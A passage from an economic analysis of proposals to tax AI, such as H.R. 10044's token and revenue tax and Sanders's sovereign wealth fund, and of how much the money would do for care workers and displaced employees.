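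The €9 overstates how much better off the owners are, since part of it replaces worn-out machines and repays the people who financed the new ones. Many households also earn both wages and profits, and owners may move their profits abroad. Still, the economy as a whole gains enough to pay for the services, as in Andersen and Kreiner's proof, but the tax has to reach the people who receive most of the gain. Besides ordinary taxes on profits, governments could try taxing robots, computing power or AI tokens. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) evaluates these three taxes.

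## Proposals to pay for care jobs from the gains of AI

A bill in the US Congress would tax AI companies and spend some of the money on care. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on 6 August 2026 with his colleagues Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Several senators want to tax AI in other ways. Some economists doubt that workers as a group will need much compensation.

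### What H.R. 10044 would do

AI companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word. The tax would fall on companies that develop, sell access to or modify large foundation models, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses.

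Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no seller to tax. In that case, the company that deploys the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Greg Casar's office, 2026).

Each year a company would owe whichever of these amounts is larger:

2% × V

3% × R

V is the fair market value of the tokens a company's models process. R is what the company earns from selling AI services, plus the value of certain deals with affiliated companies. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said companies could escape a tax on tokens alone by redefining the token.

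Most companies would probably owe the amount calculated on revenue (R). If customers pay $100 for tokens worth $100, the token calculation gives $2 and the revenue calculation gives $3, so the company owes $3. The token calculation gives more only when the value of the tokens (V) is over one and a half times R. A company that sold $100 of tokens and gave away another $80 worth through a free chatbot would owe $3.60 instead of $3. The "token tax" is therefore mostly a 3% sales tax on AI, with an extra charge for companies that give a lot away.

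Both rates depend on U-4, an official unemployment measure that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. The starting rates apply while U-4 is 5% or less, and the rates rise with unemployment above that. The headline unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point higher, so the tax would have started at its lowest rates.

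All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Its name echoes the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions in the 1930s. States, cities, tribes, schools, colleges, nonprofits and unions could compete for grants to create jobs in 17 areas, including child care, elder care, education, health, housing and local news. A person, not a machine, would have to do the main duties of each job. Each job would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, but pay would only have to meet the applicable legal minimums. Aides typically earn far more than the federal minimum, so they would probably benefit mainly from the insurance and leave.

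The House referred the bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Ro Khanna became its third cosponsor two weeks later, and PRIA lists no votes on it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Two large unions whose members teach and care for people, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, support it.

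### How many care jobs the tax would pay for

A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion a year, enough for 60,000 jobs at $50,000 each. I think $50,000 is a reasonable guess at the yearly cost of employing an aide. A full year at the median wage costs $35,800, the employer's payroll tax adds $2,700, and the remaining $11,500 or so would cover health insurance, leave and supervision.

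The $100 billion is only a round number. Casar's announcement contains no revenue estimate, and AI companies do not report their sales by the bill's definitions, so the table covers a range. Its last column shows how much the same money would raise existing aides' hourly pay instead, at about $7 billion a year for each extra dollar an hour.

| AI revenue taxed at 3% | Money raised per year | New jobs at $50,000 | Or a raise for all 4.3 million aides |
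|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 30,000 | $0.21 an hour |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | 60,000 | $0.43 an hour |
| $250 billion | $7.5 billion | 150,000 | $1.07 an hour |
| $500 billion | $15 billion | 300,000 | $2.14 an hour |

The official forecast is already for the number of aides to grow by about 85,000 a year, so 60,000 jobs would be less than one year's growth even if every grant went to home care. If the money were split equally among the 17 areas, it would pay for about 7,000 jobs in child care and elder care combined. Raising aides' median wage to the national median would cost about $51 billion a year, which is 3% of $1.7 trillion in AI revenue.

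The grants would raise the pay of people already working in care only slightly. Under the assumptions used earlier for the town with 1,000 aides, adding 60,000 jobs, all for aides, would raise aides' pay by about 0.6%, or 10 cents an hour. Where agencies cannot fill their posts at current wages, new posts on the same terms would also stay empty. The grants would have to fund better pay or conditions, so each million dollars would create fewer jobs.

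In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an article for the American Prospect, Casar sets a much larger goal: he wants the government to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The company in the earlier example spends $5,000 on AI instead of $60,000 on a junior analyst. A 3% tax on that AI spending yields $150, so funding one $50,000 job would take about 333 such replacements. Funding a job for every ten replacements would require a 100% tax. If the AI cost $30,000, the tax would still have to be about 17%.

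A tax on the AI seller's revenue captures very little of the $55,000 that the buyer saves. When AI is cheap, the tax may raise little money even if AI displaces many workers, unless companies respond by using much more of it.

Linking the tax rate to unemployment also suits care badly, because nursing homes tend to be shortest of staff in booms, when the rate would be at its lowest. The link makes sense for a programme that exists to employ people who have lost their jobs.

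### Rival sources of money

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the money would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's H.R. 10044 | AI companies, on tokens or revenue | Jobs in 17 areas, some training |
| Sanders's sovereign wealth fund | AI companies, once, in shares | Dividends for the public, education, health care, housing |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Large technology companies, on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Job programmes, higher unemployment benefits |
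| Warner's transition fund | Companies with AI infrastructure | Help for workers and employers to adapt |
| Wyden's draft | Data centre operators, on their receipts | Not settled; Wyden favours direct help for people AI harms |
| Salinas's bill | Data centres, on their electricity | Public lands, housing, clean-up of waste sites, infrastructure |

Senator Bernie Sanders would have the government take half the shares of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The justification in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is that AI draws its value from humanity's books, songs, code and research. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Congress could spend up to 5% of the shares' average value each year, and Sanders expects initial payments of about $1,000 a person.

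Paying 340 million people $1,000 each would take $340 billion a year, which would require a fund worth $6.8 trillion. A fiftieth of that annual payout would give every aide a raise of $1 an hour. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies are not yet profitable. The fund might therefore have no money for years, while a care programme needs it every month.

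Senator Mark Kelly's bill comes closer to paying for care jobs, though it doesn't name them. It would fund paid routes into work that relies on trust, physical presence and relationships, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The Treasury would advance $30 billion to the AI Horizon Fund, which would repay it from the bill's tech taxes. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. Kelly introduced it in September 2026 without cosponsors, and his office did not answer Roll Call's question about how much the taxes would raise.

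Other members of Congress prefer to tax AI infrastructure. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) ties its temporary fund to AI infrastructure to avoid taxing the use of AI. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Representative Andrea Salinas estimates that a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centres would raise $1.76 billion a year. That would pay for about 35,000 jobs, though Salinas's bill would not spend the money on care.

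Broader taxes would raise much more money. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of output a year, and about 40% of income goes to owners of capital. Taxing that income by one extra percentage point would raise up to $120 billion. Perhaps half of the income is hard to tax, because it replaces worn-out equipment or is rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Taxing only the other half would still raise twenty times as much as a 3% tax on $100 billion of AI sales. American households spend about $20 trillion a year, so a 1% consumption tax with few exemptions would raise somewhat less than $200 billion.

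Tax specialists mostly favour this broader approach. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn, according to Leddy, that a tax specifically on AI would probably do far less than its supporters hope. They would rather change how capital is taxed in general. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to tax capital gains as they build up or when heirs receive them. Under current law, an investor whose AI shares multiply in value owes no tax on the gain until she sells.

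### Which tax suits which stage

Korinek and Lockwood tie the choice of tax to how far AI has replaced human work.

| Stage | Main source of revenue | Place for special AI taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Today's economy | Wages, supported by consumption and capital | Little; governments can prepare by acquiring shares in AI |
| People earn little from work but still consume most output | Consumption, supported by capital | Tokens, robot services and digital services that households buy for themselves |
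| AI systems produce most output and use much of it themselves | Capital | Computing power and robots |

In the middle stage they favour taxing consumption because the tax reaches everyone's spending, wherever the money comes from. A constant consumption tax of 25%, for example, has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. An owner of AI shares pays it when she spends her gains, and it doesn't discourage her from investing. The tax fails in the last stage, which is defined by gains that never become anyone's consumption. If AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, keep reinvesting the output, governments can reach it only by taxing capital.

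Korinek and Lockwood compare that last problem to harvesting a growing forest. If society takes too much each year, the forest stops growing, and if it takes too little, people alive today get nothing. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With other plausible assumptions, they get 11%.

Taxing the tokens that firms use can discourage worthwhile purchases. If a nursing home can buy note-taking software for $100 that saves $102 of staff time, a 3% tax passed on in the price raises the cost to $103, so the home doesn't buy it. The home loses the saving and the Treasury collects nothing. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax tokens only in final use, through an ordinary value-added or sales tax, and exempt businesses. Casar's article proposed nearly the reverse, a higher rate on big corporations'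 use of AI than on individuals' use.

The American economy is still in the first stage, which Korinek and Lockwood would use to build up public ownership of AI companies. This resembles Sanders's plan, except that they think a government should buy its shares with tax revenue. A surprise levy on existing wealth does little damage in theory, but they consider it impractical because investors would fear another one.

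### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Casar accepts that a tax on AI might slow its adoption and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers more time to adapt. Casar answers the complaint that a profits tax would be more efficient by arguing that AI revenue would grow along with job losses, while profits might not. An AI tax would also raise money if employers dismissed workers before AI companies became profitable. That last point is a good one, but it applies only to the AI companies, since the firms that replaced their analysts would already be earning more.

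The sponsors also want to remove the tax advantage a company gains when it replaces a worker with AI and stops paying payroll tax on her wages. OnLabor, a labour law blog, describes the price of a token as in effect the wage of machine labour, and Bill Gates makes a similar case for taxing tokens and robots. Companies can deduct both wages and AI bills as business expenses, so the difference for the employer is the 7.65% payroll tax. A 7.65% tax on AI purchases would remove that difference, but it would rarely save a job. In the example of the analyst, it would add $383 to the cost of replacing her, while the company would save $55,000 in wages.

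Some economic theory supports the sponsors' position. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that when governments cannot easily redistribute income, taxing machines that replace workers can be worth the lost efficiency because it steers inventors towards tools that help workers. The argument weakens as human work loses value, since there is less left to protect.

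Critics also expect AI business to leave the country. The Tax Foundation and Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute argue that if data centres are taxed or blocked, companies can build them elsewhere. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid, provided the Treasury could collect it from foreign sellers. Its main weakness is open-weight models, which a firm could run itself. The firm would owe tax only if it was doing so to cut workforce costs, and officials would have to establish why its staff had shrunk. Asked about competition with China, Casar rejects a race to the bottom and argues that America can lead by preventing mass unemployment, but this doesn't address how the tax would be enforced.

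Many displaced office workers would have to take a large pay cut to become aides, and some could not do the lifting. The bill partly addresses this by covering other kinds of work, so a laid-off journalist could work in local news and a laid-off analyst in scientific research. But covering more kinds of work leaves less for care. The earlier evidence that nursing homes and schools recruit more easily in recessions supports the sponsors' case more than they seem to realize.

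Casar replies to critics who doubt that AI threatens jobs that an unused programme would do less harm than being unprepared. The tax makes the commitment cheaper, because it would raise little if AI sold poorly. But it could raise a good deal if AI sold well without displacing many people, and the money would then go to jobs programmes at a time of full employment.

### Jobs, cash or wage insurance

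Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. He suggested a universal basic income, which taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance. Casar calls a small basic income "dystopic" and argues that Americans want to work.

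At present the sums are too small for the choice to matter much, since $3 billion would give each American about $9 a year. At the scale Sanders proposes, cash would let families buy more care and some aides could afford to work less, so the hourly price of care would rise. Families would also have to find their own carers, so cash would be little help where none are available.

Korinek and Lockwood cite a result that governments should make income support conditional on work only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account themselves. By that test, the case for public jobs as a way to reduce idleness looks weak. The case for public jobs in care is stronger, because the client benefits whether or not the job is good for the worker.

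Wage insurance instead pays a displaced worker part of the difference between her old wage and her new one for a limited time. If it covered half, an office clerk who became a full-time aide would receive about $4,600 a year, and $3 billion would cover some 650,000 such workers, more than ten times the number of jobs the same money would create. A software developer who became an aide would receive about $50,000 a year, as much as a new job costs.

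The clerk's case costs little only if a care employer has a vacancy and pays her wage. Wage insurance would also help the newcomer but not an aide who has done the same work for ten years at the lower rate, and agencies might take advantage of it by offering lower wages. Kelly's higher unemployment benefits would have the opposite effect, because a clerk would receive about $650 a week, close to the $688 a full-time aide earns, and could afford to hold out for a better job for six months.

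### Will workers need compensating at all?

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), economist Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University thinks the need for redistribution is smaller than most people assume. Like Autor and Kausik, Tabarrok calculates workers' total income by multiplying the labour share by output. Suppose that without AI the economy grows 2% a year and workers get 60% of output. If AI raises growth to 10%, the economy after ten years is 2.13 times as large as it would have been, so workers need only 28% of output to earn the same total as without AI. If they receive 22.9%, as in a scenario based on Amodei's views, a transfer of 5.3% of GDP makes up the difference.

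| Scenario after ten years | Annual growth | Labour share | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks and adds little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

The hard case is AI that cuts the labour share sharply without adding much growth, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" automation again.

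Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with a fuller model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute published the work, and Anthropic sells AI. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). Displaced workers have to look for work elsewhere, and some stay unemployed for a time. Korinek and colleagues present their three scenarios as illustrations and don't assign them probabilities.

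| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Total labour income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, as Tabarrok's arithmetic suggests. But cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31%, because they have fewer jobs and lower wages. Making up that loss would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

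In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok calls this too pessimistic, because over ten years many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead, so fewer people will need compensation. Tabarrok adds that governments can move taxes from wages to consumption. With a labour share of 45%, workers would save a dollar of payroll tax for each dollar moved and pay 45 cents more tax on their spending, gaining 55 cents. Tabarrok also notes that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020.

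The reassuring total for labour income depends on how easily the economy can add machines. In the extreme scenario with a scarcer supply of capital, the labour share falls to 41.2% and GDP rises by only 21.3%, leaving total labour income about a sixth lower than without AI. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, so the large raise for workers outside offices assumes that machines do not become able to do their jobs too.

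Even if the total does not fall, families may struggle to pay for care, because aides and childcare workers are in the group whose wages rise. At 2025 pay, a general office clerk has to work 48 minutes to earn what an aide earns in an hour. If the clerk's pay fell by 11.5% and the aide's rose by 33.6%, that would become 72 minutes. Aides would see their biggest improvement in pay in decades, but a clerk who hired one for a frail father would have to pay the higher wage out of a smaller salary.

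Public payers would face the same squeeze. Germany's care insurance fund would collect about as much in contributions as it would without AI. If wages made up three-quarters of its costs and rose by a third, its costs would rise by about 25%, and a contribution rate of 4% would have to rise to 5%. An American state would have to fund its share of $40 billion a year in higher pay for aides, or leave its Medicaid rates unchanged and lose aides to other employers.

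National income would be enough to cover this many times over, but most of the increase would go to owners of capital, whose income governments tend to tax more lightly than wages. Growth would help public budgets somewhat. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), of Brookings and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimate that an exceptional AI boom could cut the US federal deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that effects such as longer lives, support for displaced workers and the shift of income from labour to capital could cancel more than half of that reduction.

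Tabarrok's calculations cover compensation for workers, but many people who need care are not workers. A retired widow who pays for an aide has no payroll tax to save. If the government moved taxes from wages to consumption, she would pay more for everything she bought, and would benefit only if some of the revenue went towards her care.
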